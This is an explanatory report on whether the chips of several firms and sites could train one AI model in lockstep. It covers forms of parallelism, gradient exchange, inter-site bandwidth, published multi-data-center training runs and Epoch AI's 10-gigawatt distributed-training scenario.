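# Whether rival firms' data centers and different AI chips could train one model together

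## What does it take for many chips to train one model?

AI companies train their largest models on clusters of specialised processors called accelerators, or simply chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A large cluster has tens or hundreds of thousands of them, usually of one type and under one owner. During a training run, which can last weeks or months, the chips work as a single machine, constantly exchanging intermediate results.

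People who propose a state-led "AI Manhattan Project" would pool the chips of the leading American firms, assuming that the chips could be used together in one training run. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that pooling alone would give such a project four to five times the computing power of the largest existing project, but that power would help train a single model only if the chips could work together.

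### One training step

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats one cycle, called the training step, many thousands of times. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into four phases.

In the forward pass, token sequences go through the model's layers in order, and the last layer produces a prediction for every position in the text. A formula combines the prediction errors into a single number, the loss. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and calculates, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient. A chip's memory limits how much text it can process at once, so it processes the batch in portions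 and adds up their gradients. An optimizer (a rule such as the widely used Adam) then adjusts every parameter according to the accumulated gradient.

Avesani and colleagues ran this cycle for GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model with about 128 million parameters, on a single Nvidia L40S GPU. The GPU could fit only 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time, so it processed each batch of 524,288 tokens in 16 portions before updating the model once. Large models typically use one to ten million tokens per update.

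Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so two clusters can't run steps 5,000 and 5,001 at the same time. Extra chips help only by sharing the work within a step, and all the communication between chips comes from that sharing.

### Why one chip is not enough

Training takes far more memory than the finished model does. In a common recipe, each parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) puts the total at almost 8 TiB for a model with 535 billion parameters. That would fill 44 B200s, recent Nvidia GPUs with 185 GiB of memory each. Processing text takes additional memory for the intermediate results of the computation.

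Finishing training in a reasonable time takes far more chips than fitting the training state in memory. In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) calculated both requirements for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. If a fifth of the memory stays free, 102 Nvidia H100 GPUs can hold the training state. Training on 15.6 trillion tokens in 60 days, with the chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed, takes 18,478 H100s. Meta used more than 16,000, so the estimate is about right. With Nvidia's newer B200s, the requirements fall to 45 chips for memory and 8,125 for the 60-day schedule.

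The same memory formula gives about 310 B200s for Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. American firms do not publish the sizes of their best models, but unless those are vastly larger, any big site (one data center campus with its own network and power supply) could hold many complete copies. So no single copy would have to be split between campuses, and a firm would add a second site to train faster.

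### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups don't need to communicate during the forward pass. They average their gradients only once per step, and every group then makes the same update, so the copies stay identical. At 2 bytes per number, the gradient is 256 MB for the GPT-2 example and 810 GB for Llama 3.1 405B. Most of this data can be sent in the background, because the gradients of the last layers are ready first and the chips can send them while computing those of the earlier layers.

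How fast the link must be depends on how much computation each chip does per step, because the chip can send its gradient while it computes. Computation time grows with the number of tokens per chip, while the time to send the gradient does not. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the point where the two times are equal for Google's TPU v5p as 2,550 tokens per chip per step, or 850 if the traffic uses all three directions of the TPU network. A link ten times slower needs ten times as many tokens. But larger batches help only up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra tokens per step hardly reduce the number of steps and are mostly wasted.

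Plain data parallelism also fails when a copy of the model does not fit on one chip. A variant, fully sharded data parallelism, gives each chip only a slice of the model's state. Each chip fetches the rest of a layer's parameters just before it needs them and discards them afterwards, which requires roughly one and a half times as much traffic as plain data parallelism.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. A model with 96 layers could put 12 on each of eight chips. At each boundary between chips, the activations (the intermediate results for every token) go forward, and the matching gradients later come back. The amount of data depends on the number of tokens and the width of the model, not on its parameter count. For 8,192 tokens in Llama 3.1 405B, Xu and colleagues get 268 MB per boundary, which needs a link of 134 to 268 GB/s to arrive within one or two milliseconds. The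 next chip is idle until the data arrives. Engineers therefore split the batch into micro-batches and keep several in the pipeline at once, so a chip can work on one while waiting for another. But each micro-batch then needs its own transfers in both directions.

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication across chips. Each chip computes part of the result, and the chips have to combine their parts before the computation can continue. A standard implementation does this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so every micro-batch requires about 500 exchanges. With eight chips and 8,192 tokens, each chip sends 470 MB per exchange, which takes 235 to 470 GB/s to finish in one or two milliseconds. Little of this communication can overlap with other computation, so tensor parallelism is practical only among chips in the same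 server or rack.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Wojdyla's 535-billion-parameter model has 384 experts per expert layer and sends each token to eight of them, so it uses only about 23 billion parameters per token. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens travel to the chips that hold their experts and the results travel back. This requires two exchanges per expert layer in each forward pass. At 50 GB/s, a 200 MB exchange takes several milliseconds, and the exchanges add up to hundreds or thousands of milliseconds over a whole step, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper about a widely used training library. Xu and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, needs 117 to 235 GB/s per chip. The traffic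 is also uneven because some experts receive more tokens than others.

Large runs combine these methods. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with tensor groups of eight chips and pipelines of 16 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. More than a hundred such copies ran side by side under data parallelism.

### How chips average their gradients

The averaging step is an all-reduce, an operation that adds up the numbers from all participants and gives each of them the total. If four chips have gradients of 2, 4, 1 and 5 for one parameter, each chip receives the sum, 12. It then divides by four and uses the average, 3, to update its copy of the parameter.

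In the simplest method, each chip sends its whole gradient to the other three, which means sending three times the gradient's size. Arranging the four chips in a ring halves that. Each chip cuts its gradient into quarters. In every round, it passes one quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers for that quarter. After three rounds, each chip holds one quarter that contains all four contributions. The chips then pass the finished quarters around the ring in three more rounds, until each chip has all of them. Each chip has now sent six quarters, or one and a half times the gradient's size.

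When *n* chips in a ring combine gradients of size *M*, each chip sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* × *M*, which is always less than 2*M*. But the number of rounds, 2(*n* − 1), grows with the number of chips, and each round adds the delay of a link. A ring of 1,024 chips needs 2,046 rounds. Arranging the same chips in a tree would reduce that to about 20, though the links near the root can become a bottleneck for large transfers.

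Chips on several sites would not form one giant ring but could use the hierarchical version that Xu and colleagues describe for groups of chips. The chips in each group first add up their gradients, the groups exchange only the totals, and every chip then receives the result. With two sites, the formula implies that each site sends out one gradient's worth of data per step. That amount depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on how many chips each site has.

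An all-reduce cannot finish until every chip has contributed, and even identical chips do not reach it at the same time. Devraj, Bowen and Singh recorded about 300,000 such collective operations while fine-tuning four language models on groups of four or eight GPUs (*The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, 2026). The GPUs reached the same operation hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. With tensor parallelism in an eight-GPU group, waiting took up nearly 40 percent of the communication time. The slowest GPU changed from one operation to the next, so a single faulty device was not the cause. Small differences in how long the same matrix multiplication took accounted for 78 percent of the waiting, and faster links do not reduce those differences.

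Such waits significantly slow tensor parallelism, which requires hundreds of exchanges per micro-batch, but they hardly matter for a gradient exchange once every few seconds. A permanently slower chip or site, called a straggler, is a bigger problem because it delays every step.

### From the rack to the region

Bandwidth falls and delay rises with every step outward from the chip.

| Level | Typical distance | Bandwidth per chip, each way | Delay |
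|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack (up to 72 GPUs) | metres | 900 GB/s | about 1 µs |
| Between racks | one hall | 50 GB/s | a few µs |
| Between zones of a building | about 5 km | 12–25 GB/s (1:4 to 1:2) | 20–30 µs |
| Between buildings in a region | tens of km, up to about 100 | 6–17 GB/s (1:8 to 1:3) | 50 µs or more |
| Between regions | often over 200 km | 6 GB/s or less (1:8 or worse) | 100 µs to several ms |
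| Public internet | any | roughly 0.01–0.1 GB/s per participant | tens to hundreds of ms, round trip |

The bandwidths in the first two rows are those of Wojdyla's cluster, where Nvidia's NVLink connects the GPUs in a rack and InfiniBand connects the racks. The 1 microsecond figure comes from *NUNA* (2026), a study of delays in multi-GPU systems. For zones, buildings and regions, *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks that Meta uses or plans for. It gives the oversubscription ratios in brackets, which show how far the possible traffic exceeds a link's capacity. At 1:8, the chips get one eighth of full bandwidth when they all send at once. The GB/s figures in those rows assume full bandwidth is 50 GB/s per chip.

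The delay between two data centers can't be shorter than the time light takes to travel through the glass fibre connecting them, about one millisecond for every 200 km. Bandwidth depends largely on how much fibre and equipment somebody is willing to install.

Engineers match the four kinds of parallelism to these levels. In its runs on 100,000 GPUs, Meta keeps tensor and expert parallelism inside a zone, runs pipelines between zones, and uses data parallelism between buildings. Only 11.3 percent of traffic crosses between buildings. Li and colleagues chose data parallelism for the longest links because it tolerates low bandwidth and long delay best, but this does not hold for every model. The gradient of a mixture-of-experts model covers all its experts, including the many that any given token never uses. With enough experts and low enough bandwidth, a pipeline's activations put less load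 on the link than the gradient does.

### What "joining" can mean

Chips can be combined to train one model in four ways, which differ greatly in difficulty. The ordinary case is one type of chip at one site. Using one type across several sites keeps the hardware and software uniform, but the links between sites are slower and the power supplies are separate. Using several types at one site keeps the links short, but the chips differ in speed, memory and communication software. Using several types across several sites combines both sets of problems.

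If America's leading firms pooled all their chips, they would have to train across both distant sites and different types of chip. They could avoid mixing chips by joining only the Nvidia sites, for example, and giving the TPUs and Trainium chips other work, which would leave only the distance between sites to deal with.

A run on any of these combinations can be tightly or loosely coupled. In tightly coupled training, also called lockstep or synchronous training, all copies of the model have identical parameters at every step, and no chip starts the next step until all have combined their results. In a loosely coupled run, the copies' parameters may differ for a while. The main example is low-communication training, in which sites train separately for many steps between exchanges.

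*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind ordinary lockstep training: a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. The paper also reports a training run that relied on none of them. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, at 63 percent of the efficiency of a centralised run on H100s. Training can therefore work without those assumptions, at least at that size. Llama 3.1 405B took about 1,500 times as much arithmetic, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

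Who owns the chips is a separate question from how far apart they are. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call training "distributed" when one central entity coordinates distant pools of chips, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the chips and nobody is in charge. A state-directed pool would have several owners but one coordinator, so it would be distributed in their sense and much easier to run than a volunteer network. When a chip fails in a single firm's cluster, the firm's engineers swap in a spare and restart from the last saved copy of the model, and they can count on the rest of the hardware being available. In a pool with several owners, that availability would depend on an agreement between them.

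## Which firms have already trained one model across several sites?

Google and Meta have both trained large models across several data centers, and OpenAI used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, all in full production runs. The distance between the machines is harder to establish, because companies rarely publish it and use "data center" for both a single building and a whole campus. Pooling rival firms' chips would probably require joining sites in different states, which is much harder than joining two neighbouring buildings.

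### Production runs

Google needed several data centers to train Gemini Ultra. It had trained its previous flagship model, PaLM 2, in just one, according to DCD, a data center trade publication. Google's *Gemini* (2023) describes a run on TPUv4 chips in groups of up to 4,096, called SuperPods. Google divided each copy of the model only among chips in the same SuperPod and used data parallelism between SuperPods, so the links between data centers mainly had to carry gradients. All the chips trained in lockstep. Google found its network fast enough for this, and its software overlapped communication with computation, so each training step took nearly the same time.

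Google did not publish the number of chips or the distances between sites. Its description implies at least two SuperPods, which would have about 8,000 chips, and the phrase "a large fleet" suggests many more. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told DCD that the company had trained Gemini Ultra "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". His statement rules out training on a single campus, but he would not give the number of locations.

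*Multi-Datacenter Training*, an outside report by Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), located three Google sites about 15 miles (24 km) from each other around Council Bluffs and Omaha, and a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away in Lincoln, Nebraska. Google was developing another three campuses around Columbus, Ohio. The report says Google had software called MegaScaler that could spread a lockstep run over several campuses in one region. Google has not confirmed that it trained Gemini Ultra at any of these places, so the distances show only how far apart the sites in a run could have been.

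Google kept the same design for Gemini 2.5 but used larger pods. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the run used lockstep data parallelism across several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips in multiple data centers, which means at least 17,920 chips. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing, and Google attributed the rest to hardware failures and recovery from them. This is a good result for a run spread over several data centers, but the links may still have slowed it, since the time counted as computing may include short waits for data within a step.

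OpenAI has disclosed much less about GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the computing power it needed "was not available as part of one cluster" and that "we had to go to multicluster training". His remarks come from a company discussion excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations. OpenAI also stated that it trained the model on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", in the plural. Neither statement includes a distance, a chip count or a description of how the clusters shared the work. Two clusters can be on the same campus, so GPT-4.5 is weak evidence for training over long distances.

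OpenAI's more recent GPT-6 Astra seems to have needed only one site. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, called it the company's largest training project so far. Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said at a briefing that the company had used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data center in Texas for pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. Two years earlier, Patel and colleagues had reported that OpenAI and Microsoft planned to link very large campuses and train across the country. If a single campus can now hold 100,000 GPUs, a firm has little reason to accept slower links between sites until it wants a larger run.

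Meta has published the most detailed account of a production run across buildings. It trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs in one building. According to Li and colleagues, it moved to more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings for Llama 4 and has run jobs of that size since. The links between buildings have an eighth to a third of full bandwidth, and Meta uses them only for data parallelism.

Meta uses fully sharded data parallelism, so both gradients and parameters must cross between buildings. Nearly all of this communication overlaps with computation, and only the exchange for the first layer has no computation to overlap with. Pipeline traffic is harder to overlap, and any that doesn't overlap directly delays the training step, so Meta keeps it inside a building.

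The network measurements suggest that the links between buildings handled their 11.3 percent of the traffic well. Ninety-nine percent of transmissions had delays of no more than 40 microseconds inside a building and 85 microseconds between buildings. Switches, which mark packets when queues build up, marked 0.05 percent of packets inside buildings and less than 0.01 percent of those travelling between them. Meta had switched off the network's usual congestion control because its communication software and switches with large buffers already kept traffic stable.

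Meta has not given the exact distance between these buildings. Li and colleagues place the bandwidth and delay between them at the lower end of a range that covers buildings tens of kilometres to about 100 km apart. At the speed of light in fibre, the extra 45 microseconds of delay corresponds to at most about 9 km each way. This estimate is rough, because it comes from subtracting one percentile from another and because switches also add delay, but the buildings are evidently in the same region.

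Li and colleagues say GPU utilization in these runs was high but give no figure, so it is unknown how much efficiency Meta lost by training beyond a single building. They say Meta considers only "lossless" methods, which leave the mathematics of training unchanged, because anything else would complicate the work of the teams that tune and debug the models. Meta's experience is strong evidence that lockstep training works on 100,000 GPUs over short distances, but it doesn't show whether this works over longer ones. Meta expects future runs on millions of GPUs to need regions more than 200 km apart, and it has begun to study those distances on a testbed and in simulations.

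### Longer distances

Nvidia has tested lockstep training over a much longer distance. It first trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Chicago. It then split the same number of GPUs equally between Chicago and another Oracle data center about 1,000 km away in Ashburn, Virginia. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel there and back, more than a hundred times the delay between Meta's buildings. The split run still kept over 96 percent of the single-site speed. Model FLOP utilization, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into training, fell from 51 to 49 percent.

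Nvidia used a hierarchical all-reduce, so only each site's gradient total had to be sent between the cities. The software split the exchange into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were computing. Each site kept a complete copy of the optimizer's state, so no GPU had to fetch part of it from the other city. Because the two sites still combined their gradients at every step, splitting the training between them should have affected how fast the model learned but not what it learned.

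The test has several weaknesses as evidence for a frontier run. Nvidia did not disclose the bandwidth of the link, which would have to carry about 680 GB from each site per step at 2 bytes per parameter. The run was also small by current standards. With thirty times as many GPUs, roughly Meta's scale, each step on the same batch would take about a thirtieth of the time, but the gradient would be just as large. Unless the batch also grew, there would be much less computation time for the transfer to overlap with. Nvidia also sells the GPUs, the network equipment and the software, so it has a commercial interest in the result and in its forecast that such systems could eventually use more than 500,000 GPUs.

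Microsoft has built a dedicated network for training over similar distances. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a private fibre network linking the first two data centers in its Fairwater series, the first in Wisconsin and the second near Atlanta. The sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire, a technology news outlet. Microsoft designed each site to connect hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 GPUs in a single cluster, with 100 GB/s between GPUs in different racks.

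Microsoft chose to build so far from Wisconsin because of land and power, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. It has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre across its American network, some of it new and some bought years earlier for other purposes. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft general manager, described the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job". But Microsoft also presents the network as a way to assign different kinds of work, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, to whichever site has free GPUs. Microsoft could make good use of the link this way even if no single training run ever spanned it.

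Neither announcement names a model that Microsoft or OpenAI trained across both sites, or gives the bandwidth between them. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud division, said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", because nobody had reached the necessary scale. The Wisconsin site was still under construction at the time. Microsoft did not announce that it had finished its first data center there until June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Microsoft has spent heavily on Fairwater to prepare for such runs, but Fairwater's performance in one is not public.

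A smaller company, WhiteFiber, now sells a connection of this kind. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reported that the product joins two data centers 83 km apart and presents them to customers as one cluster. The company says the connection has 136 terabits per second of bandwidth and a guaranteed round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Light takes about 0.83 milliseconds to make that trip through fiber, so better equipment could shorten the delay only slightly.

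If the full bandwidth of WhiteFiber's link is available in each direction, the link can carry 17,000 GB/s each way. That would give only 340 GPUs their full bandwidth of 50 GB/s each, or give about 2,700 GPUs one eighth of that, the lowest ratio in Meta's production runs. The link would have to carry far less if the GPUs at each site first added up their gradients, as in Nvidia's test. The 810 GB gradient of Llama 3.1 405B would then cross it in about 0.05 seconds. WhiteFiber has published measurements of the link but no results from training a model over it.

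| Case | Distance | Chips | Link between sites | Work across sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Undisclosed, several sites | At least about 8,000 TPUv4 | Google's own network | Data parallelism, lockstep |
| Gemini 2.5 | Undisclosed, several data centers | At least 17,920 TPUv5p | Undisclosed | Data parallelism, lockstep |
| GPT-4.5 | Undisclosed, possibly one campus | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
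| Meta, since Llama 4 | Probably under 10 km | Over 100,000 GPUs | 1:3 to 1:8, 85 µs | Data parallelism, lockstep |
| Nvidia's test | About 1,000 km | 3,072 GPUs | Bandwidth undisclosed, 21 ms round trip | Data parallelism, lockstep |
| Microsoft Fairwater | About 1,100 km | Designed for hundreds of thousands of GPUs per site | Private fibre, bandwidth undisclosed | No named run |
| WhiteFiber | 83 km | Undisclosed | 136 Tb/s, 0.9 ms round trip | No reported run |

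Google has also trained a model across four regions, but with a low-communication method instead of lockstep.

### One operator and mostly one kind of chip

In every case where the details are public, a single company controlled the whole run. Google has the most control because it designs the chips, owns the data centers and writes the training software. It directed the Gemini Ultra run with a single Python program. It used the same approach for Gemini 2.5, which let it monitor the state of every chip, find slow ones and trace faulty calculations to a particular device. Rival firms copying this method would have to give one program that much access to all their machines.

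WhiteFiber's product combines parts from several owners into one cluster. QTS owns the data centers, Zayo supplies the fibre, DriveNets supplies the network technology, and WEKA supplies the storage system. Split ownership is evidently not an obstacle as long as one operator assembles the parts and is responsible for the result. But these companies are contracted suppliers, and none is a competitor with its own models to train on the same chips.

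The hardware was just as uniform. Google used only TPUv4 chips for Gemini Ultra and only TPUv5p for Gemini 2.5, although it owned several generations by then. Meta and Nvidia used Nvidia GPUs. Microsoft wants to connect "different generations of supercomputers", which could mean older and newer GPUs in the same run, but those would still come from one manufacturer and work with the same software. Nvidia argues that data and pipeline parallelism hide hardware differences between sites, but its test compared one site with two and did not compare different kinds of chips.

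Sites of different sizes should be a smaller problem. Nvidia's two halves were equal, but Patel and colleagues point out that a campus with 75,000 GPUs could process three quarters as much data per step as one with 100,000. Both would then finish at about the same time, and the software would weight their gradients by the amount of data each had processed when averaging them. The same adjustment could in principle compensate for a site with slower chips, provided that those chips can exchange gradients with the others.

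## How much bandwidth does training in lockstep across distant campuses need?

Nvidia's test showed that lockstep training can work over 1,000 km, but the company did not disclose the link's bandwidth. We can roughly estimate the bandwidth needed from the size of the model, the distance between the sites and how long each training step takes.

### Gradient size, delay and step time

A message over a long link takes time for two reasons. Its first bit needs about 5 microseconds per kilometre to travel through the fibre, which is the propagation delay. The rest of the message arrives at a rate that depends on the bandwidth. Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025), in *CrossPipe*, model training across data centers in this way and add a queue, because a message has to wait if the link is still busy with an earlier one. If two sites exchange gradients once per step:

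*exchange time ≈ propagation delay + gradient size ÷ bandwidth*

This has to be short compared with the step, or the chips will spend much of the run waiting. The length of a step follows from the schedule:

*step time = training time × tokens per batch ÷ total tokens*

Training Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in 60 days, with a batch of 10 million tokens, takes 1.56 million steps of 3.3 seconds each. If two sites 1,000 km apart each hold a full copy of the model, and the exchange between them may add no more than 5 percent to each step, it has to finish in 166 milliseconds, including 5 milliseconds of delay. Sending the 810 GB gradient in the remaining 161 milliseconds requires about 40 terabits per second (Tbps) in each direction, less than a third of what WhiteFiber offers over 83 km. If the software could run the entire transfer during computation, 2 Tbps would be enough.

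Distance has little effect on the bandwidth needed in this example. Doubling it to 2,000 km would raise the requirement by only 3 percent, whereas halving the step time would more than double it. This is a problem for pooled chips, because adding a second site is meant to shorten the step by processing each batch faster. The obvious remedy is a larger batch, which gives every site more work between exchanges.

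### Critical batch size

A gradient is an estimate of the best direction in which to change the model, and a larger batch makes the estimate more accurate. Once it is accurate enough, further tokens mostly repeat what the others have already contributed. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, a study from the chip company Cerebras, describe the trade-off for a run that has to reach a given level of quality:

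*tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)*

With very small batches, a run needs close to the minimum number of tokens but a great many steps. At the critical batch size, it needs twice the minimum number of both tokens and steps. At four times the critical size, it needs five times the minimum number of tokens but only 38 percent fewer steps than at the critical size.

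Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues used a different training recipe and found almost the same exponent (0.47, against Bergsma's 0.46). A run with 100 times as many tokens should therefore tolerate batches about ten times larger. This helps training across distant sites, since the biggest runs are the most likely to need several campuses.

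### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, applies this reasoning to a much larger run. It describes 23 hypothetical data centers in the eastern United States, located near gas power plants with spare capacity and connected by a 4,800 km fibre ring. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. They would spend 100 days training a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. The run would take about 100 times as much arithmetic as Grok 4's, which was the largest when Epoch made the estimate in 2025.

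Each site would hold copies of the whole model and process a share of the batch proportional to its capacity. Epoch extrapolated a scaling law from Bergsma and colleagues to 2,000 trillion training tokens and got a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run would take about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch aimed to keep the exchange between sites under 5 percent of each step, or about 240 milliseconds.

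At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 petabits, or 144 terabytes. The sites would combine their gradients with a ring all-reduce that runs in both directions at once. Each link carries about one gradient's worth of data each way, and the longest path is one trip around the ring, which takes 24 milliseconds. Switches add 28 microseconds per site, less than a millisecond in total. With links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps), the transfer takes 192 milliseconds and the whole exchange takes 216 milliseconds, which Epoch rounds to 220.

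The following table repeats the calculation for other bandwidths. The last column is a best case in which all communication happens during computation.

| Bandwidth of each link | Exchange time | Share of a 4.8-second step | Length of run, no overlap | Length of run, perfect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Pbps | 0.04 s | 1% | 101 days | 100 days |
| 6 Pbps (Epoch) | 0.22 s | 4.5% | 105 days | 100 days |
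| 0.6 Pbps | 1.94 s | 41% | 141 days | 100 days |
| 0.06 Pbps | 19.2 s | 405% | 505 days | 405 days |

At 0.6 Pbps, one tenth of Epoch's bandwidth, the exchange takes nine times as long and adds 41 days to the run if the chips wait for it. Epoch assumed that they would wait, and called this pessimistic because part of the exchange can overlap with computation. But perfect overlap is too optimistic. In the model that Chen and colleagues use, a layer's gradient is ready to send only after the last micro-batch has passed back through that layer. If a site splits its share of the batch into many micro-batches, most of the step is over by then. The slower link would therefore add between zero and 41 days, depending on the software.

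Six petabits per second (Pbps) is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but it is plausible for a data center company. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 Pbps per pair of regions for the network layer that joins the parts of its largest clusters. The GPUs could also supply data fast enough. The smallest of Epoch's 23 sites would have about 1,530 racks with a combined external bandwidth of 44 Pbps, and its two links would together need 12 Pbps.

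Epoch put the cost of the network at $410 million. Burying the cable would cost about $53,000 per kilometre, and its 120 pairs of fibres would cost another $6,700 per kilometre, for a total of $290 million for the whole ring. The other $120 million would buy about 240 switches for each site. By comparison, Epoch expected the data centers to cost $90 billion to build and the racks of GPUs another $150 billion.

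The estimate leaves out some equipment. Epoch judged that amplifiers would add less than $5 million, but it listed no price for the optical transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. The ring would need 7,500 transceivers, each carrying 800 gigabits per second, at each end of every link, or 345,000 in all. Even if they cost $10,000 apiece, they would add $3.5 billion, about 1.5 percent of the price of the buildings and racks. The network could cost ten times as much as Epoch estimated and still be a small part of the project's total cost.

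### Would a batch of 1.1 billion tokens work?

Epoch's batch size is much less well supported. Epoch extrapolated it from a law by Bergsma and colleagues, who trained one of their larger models, with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens. Epoch applied that law to a dataset 20,000 times larger. DeepSeek-V3, Epoch's example of a real model, used batches of up to 63 million tokens. Li and colleagues at Meta put the critical batch size of recent large models in the tens of millions of tokens.

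Nvidia researchers went somewhat further in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), training mixture-of-experts models of up to 72 billion parameters with batches of up to 100 million tokens. AdamW, the usual form of the Adam optimizer, performed worse as the batches grew. Two newer optimizers, Muon and SOAP, kept training stable and used tokens about as efficiently as before. In one comparison, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with Muon on batches of 75 million tokens scored 74.0 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 73.4 percent for AdamW with batches of 25 million. Better optimizers can evidently raise the limit, but Epoch's batch is still 11 times larger than the largest in these experiments.

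Khona and colleagues expect the layers that all tokens share to limit the batch size of a mixture-of-experts model, because those layers process the full batch. The experts alone might tolerate larger batches, because each processes only part of the batch. If the model sends every token to 8 of 256 experts, the average expert processes about 3 percent of the tokens.

Different laws also give very different answers when extrapolated this far beyond the data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares four formulas for the optimal batch size, which gives the best model for a fixed number of tokens and is normally smaller than the critical size. For 2,000 trillion training tokens, Bergsma and colleagues' formula gives about 45 million tokens (with sequences of 2,048 tokens), two others give a little over 300 million, and DeepSeek's gives 2.9 billion. Zhang and colleagues' law for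 the critical batch size gives about 360 million, but it uses a stricter definition, allowing only 20 percent more training tokens than the minimum. By that definition, Epoch's figure would be 220 million, so the two laws for the critical size agree fairly well.

Both laws assume that growth continues at the same rate, but there is some evidence that it does not. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes how Merrill and colleagues took saved copies of a model from different points in its training and continued each with several batch sizes. The largest batch size that did no harm was small at first, grew rapidly and then levelled off. If the same happens in much longer runs, a square-root law will overestimate how large their batches can be.

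If the limit were 100 million tokens, Epoch's run would need 20 million steps of 0.43 seconds each, and an exchange of 216 milliseconds would make every step 50 percent longer. More bandwidth could not reduce that to 5 percent, or 22 milliseconds, because the signal alone takes 24 milliseconds to go around the ring. The exchange would then have to overlap with computation, but Epoch's calculation assumes no overlap.

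Epoch's 5 percent does not include the extra computation that even a batch of 1.1 billion tokens requires. By definition, a run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum number of tokens, so about half of the cluster's arithmetic would go towards finishing sooner. A single 10-gigawatt campus would need the same extra computation at that batch size. At a fifth of the critical size, the run would use only 20 percent more tokens than the minimum, but the sites would have to exchange gradients three times as often.

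### Meta's testbed

Whereas Epoch calculated what an ideal network would do, Meta has measured how its training software performs over long fibres, on a smaller scale. Li and colleagues connected clusters of H100 GPUs through optical equipment and added spools of fibre up to 500 km long to imitate distance. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters on 128 of these GPUs, and reduced the bandwidth by switching off up to 44 of the 48 links between two clusters, for an oversubscription of 1:16. For a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 17 billion parameters, they used a separate cluster of 64 GPUs and limited the bandwidth with software. They then used a simulator that tracks individual data packets to extend the results to 100,000 GPUs, mostly with delays of up to 1 millisecond per link.

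Epoch's network falls within the range of bandwidths that Meta tested. An average site in Epoch's scenario has about 160,000 GPUs, so a 6 Pbps link provides 4.7 GB/s per GPU, or about 1:11 by Meta's measure.

### Which kind of parallelism should cross the long link?

Epoch assumed data parallelism between sites, as in all the production runs with public details. Meta's experiments support that choice for dense models. Data and pipeline parallelism across the long link performed similarly at oversubscriptions up to 1:4, and data parallelism was 28 percent faster at 1:16. But for a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49 percent faster at 1:16.

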